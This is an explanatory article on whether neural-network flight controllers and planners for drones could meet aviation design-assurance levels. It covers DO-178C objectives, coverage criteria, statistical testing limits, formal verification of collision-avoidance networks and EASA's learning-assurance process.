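# Certifying a learned flight controller: design-assurance levels and the inner loop in PX4-style autopilots

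## What are design-assurance levels, and what is an inner loop?

Before a new type of aircraft can enter service, an aviation authority has to certify it by accepting the maker's evidence that the design is safe enough for its intended use. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Much of the evidence now concerns software. Software has a design-assurance level (DAL), from A (the most demanding) to E, which depends on the worst effect that a development error could have on the aircraft.

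Multirotors, the aircraft that most people call drones, cannot stay upright without software. A set of fast control loops, the inner loop, corrects their rotation many times a second, and slower loops above it steer the aircraft. Engineers can now train a neural network to do some or all of this work. Whether such a network could meet one of the higher design-assurance levels depends on what those levels require and which loops the network replaces.

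### Failure conditions and their targets

The grading starts before anyone writes code. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a function that misbehaves, or does something unintended, is often more dangerous than one that stops. Each bad outcome the engineers identify is a failure condition, which is an effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and its occupants, or on people below.

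For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a maximum frequency for four of them. The letters in the last column follow the scheme that Rushby describes for airborne software.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
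| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. According to the FAA, the figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators made when certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹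 per hour for each.

Rushby derives the same number another way. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic conditions apiece, and none of these conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, the probability of each must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Both derivations assume a hundred catastrophic conditions, a round number that seems to have been chosen for convenience rather than counted. Fleets have also grown well beyond the size Rushby assumes, but the target has not changed.

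The FAA does not treat a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient by itself. The figure is not convincing if experience shows that the condition can happen. A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and this rule is hard to satisfy when one computer or one network alone controls the aircraft.

### Why a level is not a failure rate

The failure rate in the table's Level A row does not mean that Level A software fails once in a billion hours.

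Engineers can measure the failure rate of a pump or a sensor, and they can combine the rates of many parts to estimate how often a whole system will fail. Failure rates are less suited to software, which does not wear out. A mistake in the code is present on every aircraft from the first day and stays hidden until some input exposes it. Aviation therefore distinguishes between a failure, which is an event after which a component no longer works as intended, and a development error, which is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation that may cause a failure.

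Developers can find the errors in simple equipment by testing everything. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The letter of the assurance level indicates how rigorous this work has to be, which depends on how bad the effect of a failure could be.

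DO-178B, the software standard in use when Rushby was writing, had 66 objectives for Level A and 28 for Level D, all meant to show that the code is correct. The higher levels just require more evidence of correctness, and Rushby finds it puzzling that this should make failures rarer.

His answer builds on earlier work by Strigini, Littlewood and others. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be sure that a given program is perfect, but one can hold a degree of belief that it is, and more assurance ought to raise that belief. Only imperfect software can fail, so

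P(failure) = P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

The probability of failure can therefore never exceed the probability of imperfection. If extra work on Level A software makes imperfection less likely, it also lowers the maximum probability of failure. This gives the scheme a rationale, though the probability of imperfection is still a judgement and can't be measured on a test bench.

Correct software meets its written requirements, but those requirements may be wrong. Software that meets the requirements its developers should have written is called perfect. In Rushby's example of a fuel system, the written requirements specify how to pump fuel between tanks, but safety depends on keeping the aircraft balanced and the engines supplied with fuel. He argues that most errors in aircraft software are in the requirements, so checking the code against them will not reveal these errors.

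### Which document does what

SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers what the aircraft and its systems must do, whether those requirements are right, and whether the finished design meets them. SAE's companion document, *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), covers the safety assessment, including the methods for identifying failure conditions and estimating their likelihood. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes equivalents of all four documents under its own numbers, so ED-79B is ARP4754B and ED-12C is DO-178C.

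None of these is law. Regulators accept them as a means of compliance, a method for showing that a rule has been met. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which covers airborne software, lets applicants propose another method if it gives equivalent software safety and the agency approves it. This flexibility matters for machine learning because DO-178C, published in December 2011, was written with conventional programs in mind. The guidance on systems is more recent and still being clarified. In June 2026, SAE International published *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* to explain parts of ARP4754B.

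The safety assessment first classifies the failure conditions of a function, such as keeping the aircraft under control. The function's level, which ARP4754B calls the function development assurance level (FDAL), is based on that classification. Designers then divide the function among items, each a defined piece of software or hardware, and every item receives an item development assurance level (IDAL). For software, developers use the IDAL to look up in DO-178C the evidence they must produce. Flight-control computer software is typically Level A (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*).

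ARP4754B has rules for when a designer may give an item a lower design-assurance level than its function. Much of the case for placing a neural network above a conventional loop depends on these rules.

### From a path to the motors

A typical multirotor has several propellers that all point upwards, and its computer can change only how fast each one turns. Báča's *Lecture 2*, from a Czech university course on drone control, models the thrust of a propeller as F ≈ kω², where ω is its speed of rotation and k is a constant. To move sideways, the aircraft must tilt so that part of its thrust points sideways. To tilt, it must rotate, which it does by speeding up the propellers on one side and slowing those on the other.

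Each layer of the autopilot in this chain compares the aircraft's state with a target, called the setpoint, and uses the difference to compute a new setpoint for the layer below. Engineers call this cascaded control. *Controller Diagrams*, part of the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, presents it as the standard architecture for multirotors.

Suppose that the path planner, at the top, puts the next position 10 m ahead of a hovering aircraft. With some plausible settings, the layers would respond like this:

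1. The position loop turns a 10 m error into a velocity setpoint of 5 m/s forwards.
2. The velocity loop finds the aircraft at rest and asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s². Since a tilt of angle θ at constant height gives an acceleration of g·tan θ, that becomes an attitude setpoint of about 11.5 degrees nose-down, with a little more total thrust to hold the height.
3. The attitude loop finds the aircraft level and asks for a rotation rate of, say, 46 degrees per second.
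4. The body-rate loop compares this with the measured rotation and asks for a torque.
5. A final step, the mixer, converts torque and thrust into motor commands: faster at the back, slower at the front.

Each loop uses simple arithmetic. Some loops multiply the error by a fixed gain (a P controller), while others add terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change (a PID controller). The limits on a loop's output matter as much as its gains. When PX4 converts acceleration into thrust, it prioritizes vertical thrust and caps horizontal thrust at √(T²max − T²z), where Tmax is the maximum thrust and Tz the vertical part. If holding altitude takes 80% of maximum thrust, horizontal thrust is capped at 60% of the maximum, even if the layers above command more.

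AeroCoder's *Controller Diagrams*, an unofficial handbook page on PX4, adds that each loop runs faster than the one above it. One reason is that each loop is designed as if the loop below it reached its setpoint immediately. This is nearly true if the lower loop settles several times faster. If it does not, the velocity loop measures no change in speed and commands still more tilt. All of that tilt arrives too late, so the loop overshoots and the aircraft starts to swing back and forth.

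The other reason is how quickly errors grow. An aircraft drifting at 1 m/s is 10 cm off course after a tenth of a second. If a gust starts it tipping at 60 degrees per second, it has tilted by 6 degrees in the same time, and after a second and a half it is on its side with no thrust holding it up. The motors limit how fast any correction can be. In Báča's model they have a time constant of about 30 milliseconds, so they complete 63% of a change in speed in that time and 95% in 90 milliseconds. Larger and heavier propellers take longer.

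The attitude and body-rate loops form the inner loop. Like the loops above, they depend on the state estimator, the software that combines sensor readings into one estimate of position, velocity and attitude. Even with flawless code, the inner loop will tip the aircraft over if the estimator gives it a wrong attitude.

### Where a network can go, and an aircraft to put it on

A neural network can enter this chain at the top or further down. A learned planner chooses paths, positions or velocities and leaves the faster loops to conventional code. A learned controller replaces one or more of the loops, and in the extreme case reads the aircraft's state and commands the motors directly. The conventional loops beneath a planner limit tilt and thrust whatever the planner outputs, but a controller that commands the motors directly has no such loop beneath it. These limits don't protect against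 a bad path, because a conventional inner loop will keep the aircraft stable while following setpoints into a building.

The example from here on is a 500 kg uncrewed cargo multirotor that flies over a town on a path chosen by a learned planner. It falls within the scope of EASA's *Special Condition Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), which covers aircraft of up to 600 kg that carry no people, in operations of medium risk or above. With nobody on board, the danger is to people on the ground, so the severity classes are defined differently. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025), written for high-risk drones, classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it is expected to cause at least one death, and as hazardous if the aircraft is lost but a death is unlikely. Loss of control is therefore catastrophic above a shopping street but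 may be only hazardous above a reservoir. If the aircraft has a parachute, EASA may treat loss of control as two failure conditions, hazardous when the parachute works and catastrophic when it does not.

The failure limits also differ for drones. EASA grades drone operations by risk from SAIL I to SAIL VI (SAIL stands for specific assurance and integrity level). In a draft that EASA opened for comment in July 2024, the limit for a catastrophic condition at SAIL VI was 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times looser than for an airliner, and several commenters still found the limits too strict. Catastrophic conditions don't always require level A either. According to EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), they can require FDAL A, B or C in vertical take-off aircraft, depending on the category. The same memorandum calls for full development assurance at SAIL V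 and VI, where a 500 kg aircraft flying over a town would probably fall. The cargo aircraft therefore needs a high level for any function that could bring it down on the town, though its maker would have to settle the exact level with the regulator.

Choosing the path is such a function, which raises two questions for the following sections. The first is whether the learned part can be certified at the level its function needs. EASA leaves machine learning out of its 2025 guidance and advises applicants who want to use it to approach the agency early. The second is whether, if the learned part cannot reach that level alone, something verified beneath it would keep the aircraft safe when the network is wrong. A conventional inner loop is an obvious candidate, but conventional code counts as verified only once somebody has produced the evidence.

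## Where does a neural network fall short of DO-178C, and can tests or proofs fill the gap?

DO-178C sets out the evidence as a list of objectives, each a claim about the software that its developers must show to be true. One objective is that the requirements are accurate and consistent, and another is that every requirement has a test. The design-assurance level determines how many objectives apply, and how many of them someone other than the author has to check. It also determines how much of the code the tests must exercise, which engineers call structural coverage. With Umer's figures for the objectives and the coverage criteria, the levels compare as follows:

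| Level | Objectives | Checked independently | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | No structural coverage |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision as well |
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision as well (MC/DC) |

The largest step is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives. At level D, developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and test the finished program against them. From level C upwards, they must also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn straight into code. They must also link requirements, code and tests in both directions (traceability), so that a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement behind it, or any requirement to its code and tests.

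Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, show how traceability helps engineers correct a fault. They developed conventional collision-avoidance software for drones, aiming at level B, and wrote their requirements in Alloy, a language that lets a computer search for contradictions and gaps. The search found a case in which the system detected a threat and did nothing. The team traced this to one requirement that did not specify when an avoidance manoeuvre should start and another that did not rank the manoeuvres when there were several threats. They rewrote both, added two more, and ran the search again without finding a counterexample. They did not complete the integration phase, so their work demonstrates the method but did not produce a certified product.

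A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted. If the network ignores a threat, its developers can change the data or the training and test again, but they can't point to the wrong weight and correct it.

### What coverage measures

Tests written from requirements cannot reveal code that no requirement mentions. Suppose a programmer adds a bench-testing shortcut that stops the motors when a certain setting equals 99, then forgets to remove it. The requirements don't mention the shortcut, so no test triggers it.

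Structural coverage is meant to find code like this. The developers run their requirements-based tests, record which parts of the program ran, and determine whether the rest did not run because a test or a requirement is missing or because the code should not be there. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) stresses that coverage measures how thorough the tests are and is not itself a way of testing. Someone who wrote tests from the code instead of from the requirements would run the shortcut, see the motors stop, and might well record that as the correct result.

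The criteria differ in how closely they look at decisions. Take a rule that stops the motors if the aircraft has landed or the operator has pressed the kill switch:

| Test | Landed | Kill switch | Motors stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 alone gives statement coverage, because it runs the command that stops the motors. Tests 1 and 2 together give decision coverage, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But the kill switch is off in both, so the code would pass both tests even if the programmer had forgotten to connect the switch.

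Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies only at level A, closes this gap. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Tests 1 and 2 show this for landing, and tests 2 and 3 show it for the kill switch.

MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite aircraft software in which a few decisions had 36 conditions or more. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying all 69 billion combinations would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. MC/DC therefore checks a lot with few tests in conventional software, where most of the behaviour depends on which branches the program takes.

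### Full coverage of a network in one test

Very little of a neural network's behaviour depends on branches in its code. Consider a small flight controller, the size of one that researchers have flown on a PX4 drone. It takes in 15 numbers describing the aircraft's motion and puts out four motor commands. In between are two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons. Every neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. The parameters come to:

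- first hidden layer: 15 × 64 weights + 64 biases = 1,024
- second hidden layer: 64 × 32 weights + 32 biases = 2,080
- output layer: 32 × 4 weights + 4 biases = 132

That makes 3,236 in all. The hidden neurons apply one further rule, called ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. The code for a hidden layer can be as short as this:

```
for each neuron:
    total = bias
    for each input:
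        total = total + weight × input
    if total > 0:  output = total
    else:          output = 0
```

Any input runs every line of the calculation. The program reaches the "if" 96 times per pass, once for each hidden neuron, and the decision comes out both ways unless all 96 totals have the same sign. The decision has only one condition, so decision coverage and MC/DC are equivalent. One test will therefore almost always achieve the coverage that level A requires. If a code generator writes out the 96 decisions separately, full coverage takes a few more tests.

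*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of a network's code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, likewise notes that a single test case can be enough for full coverage.

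If someone replaced all 3,236 parameters with random numbers, the coverage report would look the same and the aircraft would crash.

To see how much the single test leaves out, call a hidden neuron on if its total is positive and off if it is not. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network amounts to one linear formula. When a neuron switches, the formula changes. The 64 neurons of the first layer can divide the space of 15 inputs into as many as

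C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,15) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁴

regions, where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of 64. The second layer can divide these regions further. A trained network may have far fewer, but each test still samples one point in one region. At a million tests a second, visiting 2.2 × 10¹⁴ regions once each would take about seven years.

Researchers have proposed other measures, such as the share of neurons that tests turn on at least once. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel list these among the options for higher assurance levels, but add that researchers must still establish how dependable they are and which level each would suit. In the small controller, a handful of tests could turn on nearly all 96 neurons and still miss almost all of the on/off combinations.

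### Which objectives a frozen network can meet

Much of DO-178C beyond coverage applies to a network without difficulty. Dmitriev and colleagues (2021) went through the standard objective by objective, assuming a frozen network, one that stops learning before it goes into service. They proposed that systems engineers train the network and hand it to the software team as a finished design to turn into code. Writing the code is straightforward because a network consists of simple arithmetic. The written requirements for the network count as high-level requirements, and the trained network counts as low-level requirements.

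The table combines this analysis with their later work on level C.

| Objective | Levels | Can a frozen network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, version control and quality assurance are in place | A–D | Yes, as with other software |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | A–D | Yes, by review |
| The program meets them, including with abnormal inputs | A–D | Yes, by testing |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones | A–C | Only by testing, since nobody can review the weights |
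| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | A–C | No, because no weight belongs to a particular requirement |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A–C | No suitable measure exists |
| Tests cover the code | A–C | Yes, but the result means little |

All the problems are in objectives that apply only at level C and above. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every level D objective under existing standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has since agreed to a method for certifying one such network, which belongs to Collins Aerospace and recommends cruising altitudes that pilots can ignore.

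This result is weaker support for networks than it may seem. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation by a Collins engineer, describes level D software as a black box. Developers test whether it meets its requirements, but hardly anyone examines how it works or whether it does anything else. A network passes because level D omits the checks that a network can't satisfy. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is a slight increase in the pilot's workload, but the cargo aircraft's planner can fly the aircraft into a building.

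The condition that the network be frozen is hard to relax. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) point out that safety assurance depends on specifying, predicting and verifying a system's behaviour before it operates. A network that keeps learning in flight may come to behave in ways that nobody has verified.

The analysis also assumes supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Learned flight controllers often come from reinforcement learning instead, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and collects rewards for good ones. Engineers can freeze such a network too, but it has no labelled examples for a reviewer to check. The reviewer would have to judge the simulator and the reward formula, and it is much harder to predict what the network will do from a reward formula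 than from labelled examples.

### The runway-sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and a NASA contractor, tested their approach on a system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. The system is hypothetical, but they built and trained its network. They considered three versions of the system. One reads signs aloud to the pilot (level D), another can brake the aircraft if the pilot ignores a warning (level C), and the last steers an aircraft that taxis by itself (level B or A, depending on the aircraft). All three could use the same network, so the level depends on what the aircraft does with the output.

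For the level D version, Dmitriev and colleagues generated 500 labelled images with a flight simulator and kept 30% for testing. They added about 50 real images from videos pilots had filmed while taxiing. The network had to detect at least 95% of signs correctly, a threshold they chose arbitrarily. At first it did worse on the test images than on the images used to tune it. When they examined the failures, they found too few training images for some conditions and some misplaced labels. After they corrected these faults, the network scored above 99%, and they judged that it could meet all the level D development and verification objectives.

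As in ordinary debugging, the engineers found causes and removed them, but they found them in the data. They could only find causes that showed up as errors on the images they had.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues later addressed level C in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), where they examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly. Four more concern tests of the finished code, and they covered these by testing the trained network instead. They could justify the remaining five, including traceability and statement coverage, only by running two dissimilar networks side by side with a monitor that compares them. The networks stay at level D in this arrangement.

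The paper leaves the version that steers the aircraft, which most resembles a learned planner, to future work. The researchers also judged compliance themselves, without having to convince a regulator. They found that the difficulty starts above level D, which needs no new methods. Level C needs help from the architecture, and for levels B and A they had a list of ideas to investigate.

### Three billion hours

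Statistical testing could in principle avoid the need to understand what goes on inside a network. If engineers could show directly that the network fails less than once in a billion hours, traceability would matter much less.

Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of flying for T hours without one is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a network failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

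e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

For the failure limits in the previous section, this gives:

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

Three billion hours is 300 times the combined lifetime flight hours of the hundred airliners in Rushby's calculation. If one failure occurs during testing, the required total rises to about 4.7/λ hours. If the developers retrain the network to fix that failure, they have a new network and must count test hours from zero again.

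By the same arithmetic, if the runway-sign network had made no mistakes on 150 independent test images, its developers could have claimed with 95% confidence only that it misreads fewer than about 2% of such images. That bound is adequate for a system that reads signs to a pilot who can also see them.

Simulation can accumulate flight hours much faster than real flying. A thousand computers, each simulating a small drone a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion hours in about four months. But the results would support a claim about a rate of 10⁻⁹ over a real town only if the simulator produced gusts, sensor faults, ice on the propellers and unusual combinations of these about as often as they really happen. Nobody has records of events that rare, so the limit is knowledge of the environment rather than computing time.

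Another approach is to estimate rare failures from common near-failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying networks with RoMA, a method that makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence score for a wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates how often a wrong answer would score highest. On small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count is possible, the estimates were within 1% of the exact figures. They took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

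This is useful for fairly common errors. At 10⁻⁹, however, the answer depends on the extreme tail of the fitted curve, where there are almost no samples to check it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are not always normally distributed. RoMA also gives a probability per disturbed input, and converting this to a rate per flight hour again requires knowing how often each input occurs.

Testing can support a claim of one failure in a thousand hours or, with effort, one in a hundred thousand. Most of the evidence for the lower failure rates associated with levels B and A has to come from something other than testing.

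### Proving what a network will do

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Engineers specify a range of inputs and the outputs that would be unsafe for that range. A program called a solver then either finds an input in the range that produces an unsafe output or proves that there is none.

Once each neuron in a ReLU network is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula and the question is easy for a solver. The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations, which is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, for the 96 hidden neurons of the small flight controller.

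Solvers rule out most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y + 1, where x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.5. Its total is between 0.5 and 3, so the neuron is always on and the solver can ignore every combination in which it is off. The narrower the input range, the more neurons the solver can settle. In the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit of exact verification at a few thousand neurons. The small flight controller is well within that limit.

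Much of this research has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers stored the right advice for each situation in a large numeric table, and other researchers compressed the table into 45 networks of 300 neurons each to save memory. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha et al.) reports that researchers have verified about 50 safety properties of these networks. One is that the system gives no alert if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

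Solvers can also find faults in a network. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained networks on a simplified collision-avoidance policy and worked out where each piece of advice would be safe. The solver Reluplex then found thousands of situations in which the networks gave unsafe advice.

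Cofer describes a later case, closer to a learned planner, in which Collins engineers used Marabou, Reluplex's successor, to check a Boeing network that steers an aircraft around others. The network has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so it is only slightly larger than the small flight controller. Boeing's engineers had trained it by reinforcement learning and flown it in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

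Marabou proved that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction if it is dangerously close. It also found unintended behaviour. The network was supposed to keep 2,000 metres from other aircraft. The engineers checked its response at exactly that distance, excluding cases in which no permitted turn could have prevented the aircraft from coming closer, and found violations at every approach angle they sampled. They also wrote down the expected response to six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and the network violated five of these expectations. At one input point, a change of 0.02 in the inputs, on a scale where the angles run from −1 to 1, turned a hard left into a right turn.

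The faults probably arose because the training simulator seldom produced these situations. Neither the training results nor the flights had revealed the faults, which is a good reason to use proofs even where nobody requires them.

The proofs cover only the properties on the list, though. For ACAS Xu, the original table gives the right answer everywhere, so engineers can compare the networks with it across the whole range of inputs. The Boeing network had no such table, so the engineers had to think of the six encounters themselves and may have missed an important one. Structural coverage is supposed to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to specify, and a list of proved properties can't fully replace it unless someone also shows that the list is complete.

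### From one decision to a whole flight

Most of these proofs concern a single decision, an approach that Sheikhi and Bak (2023) call open-loop in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*. They point out that researchers usually check ACAS Xu this way. But a series of individually sensible turns can still end in a collision. To prove that it won't, engineers have to model the aircraft's movement and check the closed loop, in which each decision changes the next input.

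The usual method starts from a set of possible positions and speeds. The solver works out every output the network could give for that set, and a model of the aircraft gives every state that could follow. Those states become the input for the next step. Because the calculation has to round outwards so that it misses no possible state, the set grows at each step, and after enough steps it may include collisions that could never happen.

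*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) proved closed-loop safety for networks modelled on the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu. The proofs cover networks that command turns and networks that command climbs and descents, but they assume limits on how the aircraft move. When the researchers relaxed those limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) went further by analysing five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks together with the logic that switches between them. The aircraft stayed safe in every scenario the study proposed, even with some uncertainty about its starting position.

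The tools have become easier to obtain since then. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows that a 2026 release of a commercial engineering package can check ACAS Xu properties with a leading solver. These properties still describe single decisions. The closed-loop results cover a few small networks, two aircraft and chosen starting conditions, not a whole flight in changing weather.

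An inner-loop network that runs 250 times a second produces 2,500 outputs in ten seconds of flight, compared with ten for a collision-avoidance network that updates once a second. A proof also needs a model of the flight that includes motor lag, shifting cargo and wind. Tracking the growing set of possible states through thousands of steps may not give a useful answer.

It may be easier to look for a set of safe states that the aircraft can never leave in one step. An aircraft that starts inside the set stays there for as long as the assumptions hold, so the solver needs to check only a single step. The check at 2,000 metres used this method, with the minimum distance as the edge of the set. For a multirotor, the set would have to combine tilt, rotation rate and speed, and finding one that works is a large part of the task.

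### Getting credit for a proof

A proof helps with certification only if the regulator accepts it as evidence. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use formal methods to meet DO-178C's objectives. Under DO-333, proofs can complement testing but cannot replace it entirely.

Tests are still worth keeping, partly because a proof applies to a model of the software. Marabou could handle only linear constraints, so the Collins engineers removed the function at the Boeing network's output and converted the results afterwards. They also had to hold one input constant in each run. A flight computer also rounds its numbers, and a solver that treats them as exact may miss a case right on the boundary. Tests on the actual computer can reveal differences between the model and the program.

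If developers skip a check because a tool has done it for them, they need evidence that the tool works. Gathering this evidence is called tool qualification. DO-178C specifies when a tool must be qualified, and another document, DO-330, specifies how to do it. A code generator can put an error into the flight software, so it must meet stricter requirements than a solver, which can only fail to detect one.

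Developers want to use a solver's finding that no counterexample exists as evidence, but that finding depends on the solver being right. When a solver does find a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network on it. Some solvers can also output a proof for a smaller program to check, which is easier to qualify than the solver.

Training software fits badly into DO-178C's tool-qualification scheme. Its output is the network, so it can put an error into the aircraft. Developers don't normally have to qualify a tool if they fully verify its output, and for a compiler they can do so by testing the compiled program. Full verification isn't available for a network. Qualifying the training software would not help much, because a flawless training program can still produce a bad network from poor data.

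It is also unclear how much evidence would be enough. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report written to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list the kinds of evidence that a learned component needs, from the quality of its data to the behaviour of the finished code. They leave open how much evidence each level of criticality requires.

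Cofer thinks small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could reach even level A, if their developers control the data rigorously and can justify the absence of unintended behaviour. They might do this with formal methods, ordinary mathematics or very dense testing of the inputs. Dense testing works for two or three inputs, but the small flight controller has 15. Trying ten values of each gives 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 32 years at a million tests a second. Developers of such a controller would have to rely on proofs, particularly closed-loop proofs.

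A planner that uses a camera is much further from meeting these conditions. Even the small images in the runway-sign study, at 128 by 128 pixels, contain 49,152 numbers each. A solver could check that slight changes to one image do not change the planner's choice. But proving that the cargo aircraft never flies into a crane would require a mathematical description of every image that shows a crane in the way. Engineers use a network for this task because they cannot write such a description.

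## What would regulators approve today, and does a PX4 drone need DO-178C at all?

Regulators accept evidence short of a proof for conventional software, but they have not yet accepted much for machine learning. The FAA has agreed on a method for one level D system that advises pilots, and EASA's guidance for early applicants stops at level C. The cargo aircraft's planner would probably need more assurance than either covers.

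Most drones that run PX4 don't need DO-178C evidence. For example, nobody asks for it when a small drone surveys a field. Whether the standard applies depends mainly on the size of the aircraft and the number of people beneath it.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Development assurance is meant to find mistakes in requirements, design and code. A network's mistakes mostly come from its data and training, so EASA has added a counterpart called learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues define it as planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and be robust.

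Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based landing guidance, stretched the V into a W, whose steps appear in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021). For the cargo aircraft's planner, they would look roughly like this:

1. Systems engineers write the planner's requirements, such as a minimum distance from buildings.
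2. The developers collect and label data, check its quality, and divide it into sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. They choose a type of network and a training method, and train the network.
4. They verify the trained model. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the model into a program for the flight computer.
6. They test that program and integrate it with the other software.
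7. They verify the data and the learning independently, then check the planner's requirements and finally those of the whole system.

Step 5 needs its own evidence because the training computer and the flight computer may calculate slightly differently. What the developers proved or measured in step 4 applies to the aircraft only if the conversion preserved the model's behaviour.

One of EASA's objectives for step 4 calls for a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the network may do in service than in testing. A textbook version uses Hoeffding's inequality. If the test set contains n independent examples from the conditions in which the planner will fly, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

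true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 examples, and a tenth of a point takes 1.5 million. Even the smaller margin isn't very reassuring. With an error rate of 0.1%, a planner that chooses a path once a second would make three or four wrong choices among its 3,600 each hour. Consecutive camera images are also nearly identical, so an hour of video contains far fewer than 3,600 independent examples.

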